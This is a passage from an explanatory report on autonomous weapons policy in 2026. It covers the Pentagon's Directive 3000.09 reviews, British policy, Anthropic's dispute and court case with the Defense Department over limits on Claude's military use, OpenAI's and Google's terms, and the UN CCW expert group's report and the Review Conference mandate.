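| The same gun on an uncrewed ship, with a remote supervisor | No | It defends a deployed uncrewed vessel against objects |
| A drone that can attack only the tank its pilot marked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| A device that automatically disables drones' electronics | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
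| A munition that searches for radars | Yes | It finds the particular radar itself |
| A base's gun that fires at approaching people by itself | Yes | The exemption for defence covers only objects |

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what the military intends. A drone whose software could run it autonomously still qualifies if nobody intends to use it that way. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that policy alone makes some weapons in service semi-autonomous, though they are capable of acting fully autonomously. Commanders may not use such a weapon autonomously without the senior approvals, but this restriction is an order, which is easier to change during a war than a weapon's hardware.

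### What must the reviewers find?

Before development, the reviewers mostly look at designs and plans. The design must allow appropriate levels of human judgment, keep attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and account for risks to people and things that are not targets. The military must also have a plan for testing, and its lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.

Before the military fields the weapon, reviewers must confirm that testers have tried it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. They must also confirm that trained operators can understand what it is doing and switch its functions on and off, and that engineers have shown they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Somebody must also monitor changes in how and where the military uses it.

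The ten munitions that search 100 square kilometres for enemy radars would need both reviews. The directive turns the American idea of control as carrying out the commander's intention into a procedure, so the reviewers would check that the munitions stop after the hour their commander intended. It requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" but sets no maximum duration, area or error rate. An "unintended engagement" is one against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, or one that causes more civilian harm than the law and their orders allow.

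The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need", which the directive doesn't define. Human Rights Watch calls this a significant loophole. Unlike the 2012 waiver clause, the 2023 one doesn't expressly rule out waiving the legal review, although another paragraph still requires that review for every weapon. A defence law for the 2026 fiscal year also requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

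It is hard to tell how strict the reviews are. The rule is the best known on autonomous weapons, but in 2019, seven years after it was introduced, a department spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through a review. The procedure may have discouraged risky proposals, or the armed forces may have kept to weapons that were exempt or still experimental.

More recently, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at how the department applies its rules on AI in general. It surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them weapons. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project after deployment. The office that helps teach staff about the principles had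 filled three of its ten posts. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that some projects were at an early stage and that the principles come from a memo, not a binding instruction. The sample is small, and the GAO was not testing the senior reviews, but those reviews are supposed to guarantee monitoring after fielding, among other things.

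### What has changed since 2012?

The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 but changed the policy less than that suggests. Breaking Defense reported that most of the growth came from adding a flowchart, the department's ethical principles for AI and a working group to advise the reviewers. An official quoted by DOD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". The Arms Control Association observed that the new text still did not explain "appropriate levels of human judgment".

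The 2012 text let supervised weapons skip the review only if they defended crewed bases or vehicles. In an important change, the 2023 text also let weapons defending uncrewed ones skip it. This is sensible if the aim is to protect expensive equipment from missiles, but the case for skipping the review is weaker when there are no lives aboard to weigh against the risk of a mistake.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a third version, so the 2023 version still seems to apply.

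Other documents have changed faster. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the doctrine envisages a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for a separate command for autonomous warfare, as The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes.

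### Does the directive require a human in the loop?

People, including some at the Pentagon, often claim that American policy requires a human in the loop. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who told reporters in June 2026 that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, and never used that phrase. The 2023 text doesn't use it either. In the senior review, officials decide which weapons may select and attack targets without further human intervention. A munition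 with no radio link could pass this review, even though nobody could approve or stop a strike after launch.

The official may have meant that a person always decides to use the weapon and remains responsible for it, but that is also true of a mine. Another official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This describes current practice, not what the department's rules allow, and it is accurate only if older automatic weapons such as the Phalanx don't count as AI.

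Congress may write the judgment requirement into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee approved a defence bill in June that stresses human judgment and responsibility while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology. The bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and require it to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't explain what that judgment would involve. A law would be harder to change than a directive, but it would leave the same uncertainty about what the words require.

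### How does British policy compare?

The British government makes a stronger promise than the American one, but about a less clearly defined class of weapons. It says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. When a House of Lords committee asked it in 2023 to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, it declined. The United States has a detailed definition but does not rule out any weapon that meets it.

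In its 2022 policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence said the "context-appropriate human involvement" it requires could mean supervising a system in real time or controlling it through limits people set beforehand. Both governments might therefore accept the radar-seeking munitions, Britain because a person set the area and the hour, and the United States because three officials approved the design. The Cove, an Australian Army website, treats the different phrases Australia's allies use as separate policies based on the same law.

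The two procedures also cover different systems. An American reviewer first asks whether the weapon selects its own targets. The main British rulebook, which the ministry published in 2024, covers AI throughout defence and makes a senior officer in each major part of the organisation responsible for it. A system like Lavender, which recommends people as targets, would fall under the British rules but would not need the American senior review, because a human orders the strike. A simple automatic weapon that selects its own targets without AI would need the American review but fall outside the British AI rules, although Britain would still have to review its legality.

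### What did Anthropic refuse?

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The contract prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted both limits removed and gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*.

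Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the department makes military decisions and said that his company had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that today's most advanced models "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that the department had turned down an offer to work together on making them more reliable. Anthropic said that the department's proposed new contract language made "virtually no progress" on either limit (Fortune, 2026).

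The department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said publicly that it had no interest in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. If both men meant what they said, neither expected Claude to run such a weapon soon, and they disagreed about who should decide when it could.

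The department treated the company's veto as a loss of control. A commander who depends on Claude during an operation needs to know that it will not stop working because a supplier disapproves. Trump's June memorandum made this general policy by requiring the government to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that the armed forces rely on. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed. Advocates of a ban see a machine that chooses its own targets as the threat to human control, while the department also sees a threat in a supplier that forbids certain uses.

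### What did the courts decide?

In March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which shut it out of military work. The company sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as The Straits Times reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*.

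Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). She had a point, since limits are easier to plan around when a supplier announces them in advance. But they can still cause trouble for an army whose plans already depend on the product.

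After the September ruling, Anthropic was considering whether to ask the full appeals court to review it. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the panel also delayed when the decision would take effect. The judges were deciding what the government may do to a supplier that thinks AI models are not reliable enough to choose targets, not whether the supplier is right about the models.

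### What can a reliability argument support?

Amodei's argument about weapons is roughly this:

1. A company should not knowingly supply a product that puts soldiers and civilians at risk.
2. Today's models would do so if they selected and attacked targets without a human.
3. Anthropic should therefore not supply them for that purpose today.

Engineers could make the second premise false, and Amodei plainly hoped they would, since he wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". His argument supports a limit that ends when the models and their safeguards are good enough, not a permanent ban. The company's contract also limited mass surveillance, but that limit wasn't meant to expire. Amodei called mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and a more accurate surveillance system would only make that worse.

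This puts Anthropic much closer to Arkin than to the campaigners who object to death by algorithm. On this view, human control is a safeguard against a machine's mistakes, and people can relax it as the mistakes become rarer. Amodei sounded more like the campaigners when he praised the critical judgment of trained troops, but he treated machines' lack of it as a problem that proper oversight could solve.

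The limit is also narrower than it looks. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely", but the directive counts a weapon as autonomous even if a supervisor can stop it. Claude could therefore perhaps select targets for a supervised weapon without breaking Anthropic's limit. The evidence on bored and hurried supervisors suggests that this gap is important.

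A conditional limit also needs a testable condition, and Amodei did not give one. Suppose the company would accept one wrong target in 1,000. If testers run *n* independent trials and see no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, so they would need about 3,000 trials without an error. The result would hold only for conditions like those in the trials, and a real enemy will try to create different ones.

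The Pentagon could argue that its senior review already tests reliability, since an unreliable weapon should fail it. If the review works, Anthropic's limit adds little. But the officials who run the review work for the organisation that wants the weapon, one of their colleagues can waive it, and outsiders rarely see the results. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because a massacre by a Claude-guided weapon would badly damage its business. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has published the error rate at which it would change its position.

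### What did OpenAI and Google accept?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the department at the end of February 2026, just after Anthropic's deadline passed. The agreement allows the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. It bars the department from using them to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

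OpenAI's limit sounds like Anthropic's, but it applies only where the government's rules already require human control, while Anthropic's applied whatever those rules allowed. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate levels of human judgment, which the United States has long insisted is not the same as control. Read literally, the clause may therefore exclude very little. A separate provision refers to the testing that the 2023 directive requires, and OpenAI says it tied the agreement to the rules in force at the time so that later changes would not loosen it. This could matter once the department issues its new version of the directive.

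OpenAI also relied on a technical barrier by agreeing to run its models only on remote servers, not on the weapons themselves. A drone cut off by jamming could not use these models, even though jamming is what makes autonomy most attractive. But the barrier restricts where the models run more than what they decide, because a model on a server could still choose targets for drones that stay connected.

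Google once had a broader rule than either company. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, it promised not to develop AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. The promise applied however autonomous or reliable a weapon was, so better models would not have made such work permissible. Google removed the promise in February 2025. Its revised principles call for appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Two senior executives explained the change by citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead in AI, which is a company's version of the rivalry argument against a ban. Google had made the promise only to the public, so it could withdraw it without the agreement of any customer or government.

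## What did states agree in 2026, and what was removed to reach agreement?

The UN expert group adopted its report on 5 September 2026. The report describes which weapons count as autonomous and affirms that using them lawfully requires control and human judgement. To get every government to agree, the group removed many of the specific rules about what that control involves. In November the parties to the CCW gave the group two more years to develop an instrument, but did not decide whether it should be binding.

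### A ban that would cost almost nothing

A government can support a ban without giving up any weapons if it defines the banned weapons narrowly enough. In a paper for the expert group in April 2018, China listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons:

- They carry enough force to kill.
- They perform their whole task without human intervention or control.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
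- They kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and may expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

Hardly anyone would build a weapon like this, because it would endanger its owner as much as the enemy. The ship's defence gun falls outside the list because its crew can switch it off, and the radar-seeking munition does too because it attacks only certain emissions. Even the ten Ukrainian drones in "Terminator mode", which had no link to an operator, would probably fall outside it, since nothing suggests that they taught themselves new abilities. A weapon that attacks regardless of its target is also already illegal.

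China said in the same month that it supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but did not propose banning their development. In 2022 it used the five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" weapons and suggested regulating "acceptable" ones. This resembles the two-tier approach, except that almost nothing would be prohibited. China could reply that a narrow ban the major powers accept is worth more than a broad one they ignore. It could add that it left its list open to additions, but if a weapon must have every feature on the list to be banned, each addition makes the ban narrower.

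### What does "identify" add?

The expert group described weapons by what they do. This covers far more weapons, but the choice of a single verb can still exclude some. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, Reaching Critical Will's newsletter on the talks, reports that delegations disagreed in September 2025 about whether to add "identify" to the functions in the description. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed covering systems that can "select and engage a target" without human intervention.

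Adding "identify" to "select and engage" means a weapon has to meet three conditions, instead of two, before the rules cover it. A weapon can hardly attack tanks without telling them from other things, but suppose one computer recognises military vehicles in a drone's video and a separate missile then chooses which of them to hit. The missile selects and engages a target, but its owner could argue that it doesn't identify one and so falls outside the rules. A pressure mine might also fall outside them, because it reacts to weight without identifying anything.

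The group's draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included "identify" but reduced the first problem. (LAWS is the UN's abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapons systems.) The draft described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components, so the computer and the missile would count as one system if they worked as one, wherever the designers had put the software.

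The key words in the version adopted in September 2026 are "is capable of". According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the adoption that whether a weapon counts depends on its capability, not on its primary function or the purpose of its design. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose and function. The adopted wording is broader than the Pentagon's directive, which goes by intended use.

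The description also kept the June draft's exclusion for attacks in which people have determined the specific target or group of targets. As an example of a group, the chair gave a particular formation that people had identified, and he explained that choosing a category of targets is not enough.

The ten munitions that search for radars would therefore be autonomous, unless analysts had found, say, four radars beforehand and the officer had sent the munitions against those four. The answer is less clear for a drone that can hunt by itself but attacks a tank its pilot has marked, because a person determined the target. An army that owned many such drones would probably rely on the exclusion, and investigators would have to find out what the pilot had done.

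The chair gave this explanation orally. Ireland and Colombia later treated it as part of the group's agreement. Türkiye stressed that the characterization was only descriptive and that states could still change it.

### How "control" entered the drafts

When the expert group agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, it mostly avoided the question of control. Under the principles, humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and "human-machine interaction", which could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure compliance with international law. A government could meet this standard by testing a weapon carefully and then letting it operate without further human involvement. The word "control" appeared mainly in a reference to a responsible chain of human command and control.

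In 2024 the chair circulated the first drafts of an instrument, which went further with a call for context-appropriate human judgement and control. By May 2025 the draft also restricted autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, as the ICRC later noted. The United States opposed combining judgement and control "in a single package", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

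The draft of December 2025 kept the phrase and explained it. States should ensure human judgement and control through measures including these:

- A human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics, within a responsible chain of command.
- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example by limiting its targets, duration, area and number of attacks.
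- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it disables itself.
- It operates only within a defined perimeter and against military objects.

This list addressed nearly every purpose of control. The limits on effects protect civilians, the chain of command helps to identify who is responsible, and the rule about missions restricts the weapon to what its commander intended. The list also included a few words about ethics that people making the dignity argument could rely on. It was a fairly good compromise, although it used "should" throughout and the group agreed to it only provisionally.

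By July 2026, the drafts had grown stricter in some ways. The 5 June version called for predictability, reliability and traceability, and the July version added explainability. But the July version no longer restricted the weapons to military objects. In a statement on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the draft as it was or strengthen it. It also asked them to add "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

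### What changed in the last week?

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. Machine-generated transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) record the reactions. A speaker from Nottingham University pointed out that the main clause no longer had "human" before "control". The chair had also added "as feasible" to a paragraph on human judgement. Sri Lanka objected that these words would let commanders weigh a legal duty against operational convenience. Stop Killer Robots worried that governments would treat the control measures as a list of options.

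Delegations discussed most of the draft in open session that afternoon, then discussed the paragraphs on human control in a closed meeting. The public record therefore shows who criticized some provisions but not who asked for every deletion. Human Rights Watch blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States", without linking either country to a particular change.

This table compares the December draft with the adopted report, as the chair, the delegations and Human Rights Watch described it:

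| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What lawful use requires | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Which law | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Prohibition removed |
| Making, storing or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully | States must refrain, with narrow exceptions | Removed |
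| Weapons that change their own mission | Not significantly without human intervention | Removed |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Recommended | Removed |
| Restriction to military objects | Recommended | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Removed |
| Design and development | Must take the rules into account | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though the July draft had all four |
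| Responsibility | Stays with states and people | Kept |
| Bias | States should reduce it | Kept |

Brazil's delegation said a week later that reliability, predictability and traceability had been in all the previous versions, but the December draft did not use those words. The final report therefore removed language that advocates had gained only in the first half of 2026.

### Whose reasoning did the deletions serve?

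The dispute over predictability and related terms is the best documented. On 3 September the United States said it would prefer to delete the provision because of its terminology. Israel agreed and said it was unclear what standard "traceable" set. Türkiye wanted to qualify "predictable" rather than delete the provision, arguing that nobody can guarantee how a learning system or a human operator will behave.

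Pakistan replied that it wasn't seeking absolute predictability, and that nobody could be held accountable without traceability. Switzerland asked how an army could assess harm to civilians if it could not predict what its weapon would do. The United Kingdom had taken a middle position the day before, saying that none of these terms had a distinct legal meaning, according to another United Nations transcript. It added that "traceable" usually concerns reconstructing how a system reached its output rather than finding the person responsible. It would have kept "explainable", but the chair then removed that term before the others.

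Dropping these words helped governments that want to define control for themselves, but their military reasoning did not require it. As Ukraine's delegation noted, any responsible commander wants a reliable and predictable weapon. The Pentagon's own ethical principles for AI include reliability and traceability. The United States seems to have objected mainly to an international standard that other countries could use to judge its weapons. Advocates of a ban lost more, because protecting civilians depends on predictability, and holding someone responsible often depends on records of what the weapon did.

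The loss of the prohibition on weapons with unpredictable effects was probably more serious, because the prohibition came close to the ICRC's whole idea of control. The United States had raised technical concerns about the paragraph and said that it overlapped with others. Opponents can argue that little has changed, because the ICRC itself considered the prohibition an expression of the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. If so, such weapons are still illegal, but an advocate who accuses an army of using one must again argue from the general rule, without an agreed text that applies it to autonomous weapons.

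Russia opposed the provision on reviewing modified weapons as redundant, and the United States said it could not accept it. Yet the Pentagon's directive already requires new approvals when the military substantially changes a weapon's algorithms. Here too, the American position is better explained by resistance to an international requirement than by a view about good practice.

It is less clear who removed the rule against weapons changing their own missions. Türkiye was still giving its interpretation of what appears to be this rule on the evening of 4 September, and Norway later listed it among the losses, so the group probably dropped it in the final hours. The removal would matter if the ten munitions found no radars and made their own search area ten times as large, which would also multiply the expected wrongful matches by ten. Under the December draft, states were to prevent such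 a change unless a human intervened. Under the adopted report, a critic would have to show that the wider search broke the general rules on attacks.

Russia again called the paragraph on design and development redundant. It wanted to substitute a passage from the group's 2019 report about considering risks, including civilian casualties, loss of control and proliferation, when designing and testing weapons. South Korea thought this could work. Brazil answered that only the existing paragraph applied the prohibitions to the design stage, when engineers make choices that affect later users. Russia's alternative would have replaced a reference to the rules with a list of dangers for engineers to consider. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report included neither. The omission suits governments that see development as a national matter, and it fits India's concern that rules might impede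 legitimate research.

The reference to ethics was removed without a public explanation. It was the only part of the control clause that supported the dignity argument, which holds that a machine should never choose whom to kill, even lawfully. The clause now requires human control only as a means of complying with the law, which is how the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia had understood human control in 2025.

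Human Rights Watch also reported that the text now covers only IHL instead of all international law. That may slightly overstate the change, because the chair described the standard as international law applicable in armed conflict, and many lawyers hold that human rights law continues to apply during a war. The wording still excludes policing, and the use of autonomous weapons in policing is one of the ICRC's reasons for wanting to prohibit those that target people. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, the chair was trying to match the preamble of the CCW, which every party has already accepted, and this probably explains the wording. A treaty about weapons in war is not an obvious place to regulate the police, but the change also suits governments that consider IHL sufficient.

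The chair took responsibility for deleting the paragraph against making, storing and transferring unlawful weapons. Some delegations rejected its use of "shall" as treaty language, but he thought that "should" might weaken duties that states already have. He left the issue for later negotiations. Germany, Austria, Brazil and several others regretted the deletion. Without such a rule, a government could accept that it must never use a certain weapon and still stockpile it. That would worsen the problem of trust between rivals, since other countries would have only its word that the weapons would stay in storage.

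Separating "human" from "control" probably matters less than it first appears. France's delegation said the final report confirms that humans exercise control over autonomous systems, and Italy's said they may do so directly or indirectly. Under the report, therefore, one machine cannot count as the controller of another. But "indirectly" could cover a commander who sets limits and never sees the target, which Human Rights Watch would not accept as control at the time of the attack. The new wording also separates judgement from control, as the United States had wanted in 2025.

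### How five delegations read the same text

AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen announced the agreement before the text was public. Delegations soon gave different accounts of what they had accepted. Most spoke at a preparatory meeting the following week, but Türkiye had recorded its interpretation before the adoption. The delegations' statements all come from machine-generated United Nations transcripts.

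The United States praised the report for explaining why complying with IHL requires control and human judgement, and how the two relate. It treated the report as a clarification of the law that experts should continue to refine. It wanted several more years of work, with more sessions and separate groups for legal and technical questions.

Russia said its position had not changed. It welcomed the report and hoped the Review Conference would endorse it, but wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. Since Russia holds that each state should choose its own methods of control, the agreed requirement would constrain it very little. The deletions made it easier to read the requirement this way, because the longer list of measures had given other states something to compare Russia's methods with.

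Türkiye's reading was the most detailed and the most restrictive. In its view, the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It read the word "must" as only restating duties that each country already has. Türkiye's own duties do not include those of Additional Protocol I, because it never joined that treaty. It also said that no one should have to share source code or training data, and that the group's work should neither lead to a binding instrument nor serve as the basis for one.

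This last point contradicts Austria's view of the report's purpose. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, and that the result was well below its expectations. But it considered the agreed elements a solid basis for a treaty. It said that another round of deliberation would not resolve the issues left open after the final week, and asked for a mandate to negotiate.

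The ICRC was pleased that the report affirmed control and human judgement in the use of force, and the principle that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. It regretted that the report mostly recalled general principles instead of giving practical guidance to the people who build and use the weapons. Its delegate said the group had completed its mandate and had no reason to go on discussing.

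The report was written to allow each reading. Its recommendations asked the Review Conference to endorse the elements without prejudging the nature of any instrument. A reader who wants a treaty can treat the elements as a first draft, and one who doesn't can treat them as a summary of existing law. The difference would matter only once states decided what to do next.

### Growing support, and a vote in New York

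Support for negotiations grew while the text became weaker. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. By August 2026 more than 70 did, including 66 parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, 70 of them parties. Those 70 are a majority of the 128 parties, but the CCW decides by consensus, so they cannot outvote the rest.

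Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol. Seventy parties would be enough. But the conference would probably still decide by consensus, so the same governments could block the protocol there.

In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and decides by majority, passed a resolution calling for negotiations, with 163 states voting for it. The UN has 193 members, and roughly 65 of them are outside the CCW, so nearly 100 of the 163 must have been parties to the convention, many more than the 70 that had backed negotiations in Geneva. Voting for a resolution is an easier commitment, because it binds no one and doesn't tie a government to a particular draft. But the vote showed that support extended beyond a small group of campaigning states.

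### Who blocked the word "negotiate"?

The Review Conference ran in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, advocates had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. The ICRC also wanted negotiations in 2027. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reported that New Zealand joined Brazil, Austria and four other states in proposing negotiations.

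The conference's Swiss president did not name the delegations that had objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that the United States and Russia had opposed a binding agreement. Advocates likewise blamed major military powers, including those two. The United States and Russia are the most likely objectors, but others may have joined them. Türkiye had rejected any move towards a binding instrument in September, and India had asked for more time to deliberate. A government that disliked the word could also avoid blame by staying quiet while the United States or Russia objected.

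The conference replaced "negotiate" with "develop", although the president and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of "elaborating" an instrument. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

The new mandate allows the group to draft complete articles, whereas the previous one asked only for the elements of an instrument. The group is free to restore the deleted rules or add the ICRC's prohibition on weapons that target people. The president expected it to work out which weapons IHL prohibits and which ones states could regulate instead, so the two-tier structure has survived. But governments would not have to accept a complete draft, and the group could spend two years on a text and then recommend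 a political declaration or a set of voluntary practices.

In practice, drafting an instrument together is much like negotiating one, since delegations will argue over the same sentences. The missing word matters mainly because states that negotiate a treaty have accepted that a treaty is the aim, even if they later fail to agree on one. Under the new mandate, Russia can take part in every session without accepting that aim.

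Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". The president also thought the outcome was a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. Nakamitsu acknowledged that it fell short of the binding instrument that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted by the end of 2026. She was also disappointed that procedural disagreements had prevented the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing convention.

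Advocates were much less satisfied. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and said states still had to find a way to act on the call by 163 states in October. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that delaying a binding instrument put civilians at risk while armies were already deploying the technology. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch complained that the decision did not set out the steps needed to adopt new rules.

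Opponents of a treaty got much of what they had asked for in September. The United States had wanted several years of expert work, India had wanted time, and Russia had wanted the expert group to continue under a mandate acceptable to all. But they had to accept that the group would work on an actual instrument and address by 2028 whether it should be binding. The group's answer will still be subject to the consensus rule.
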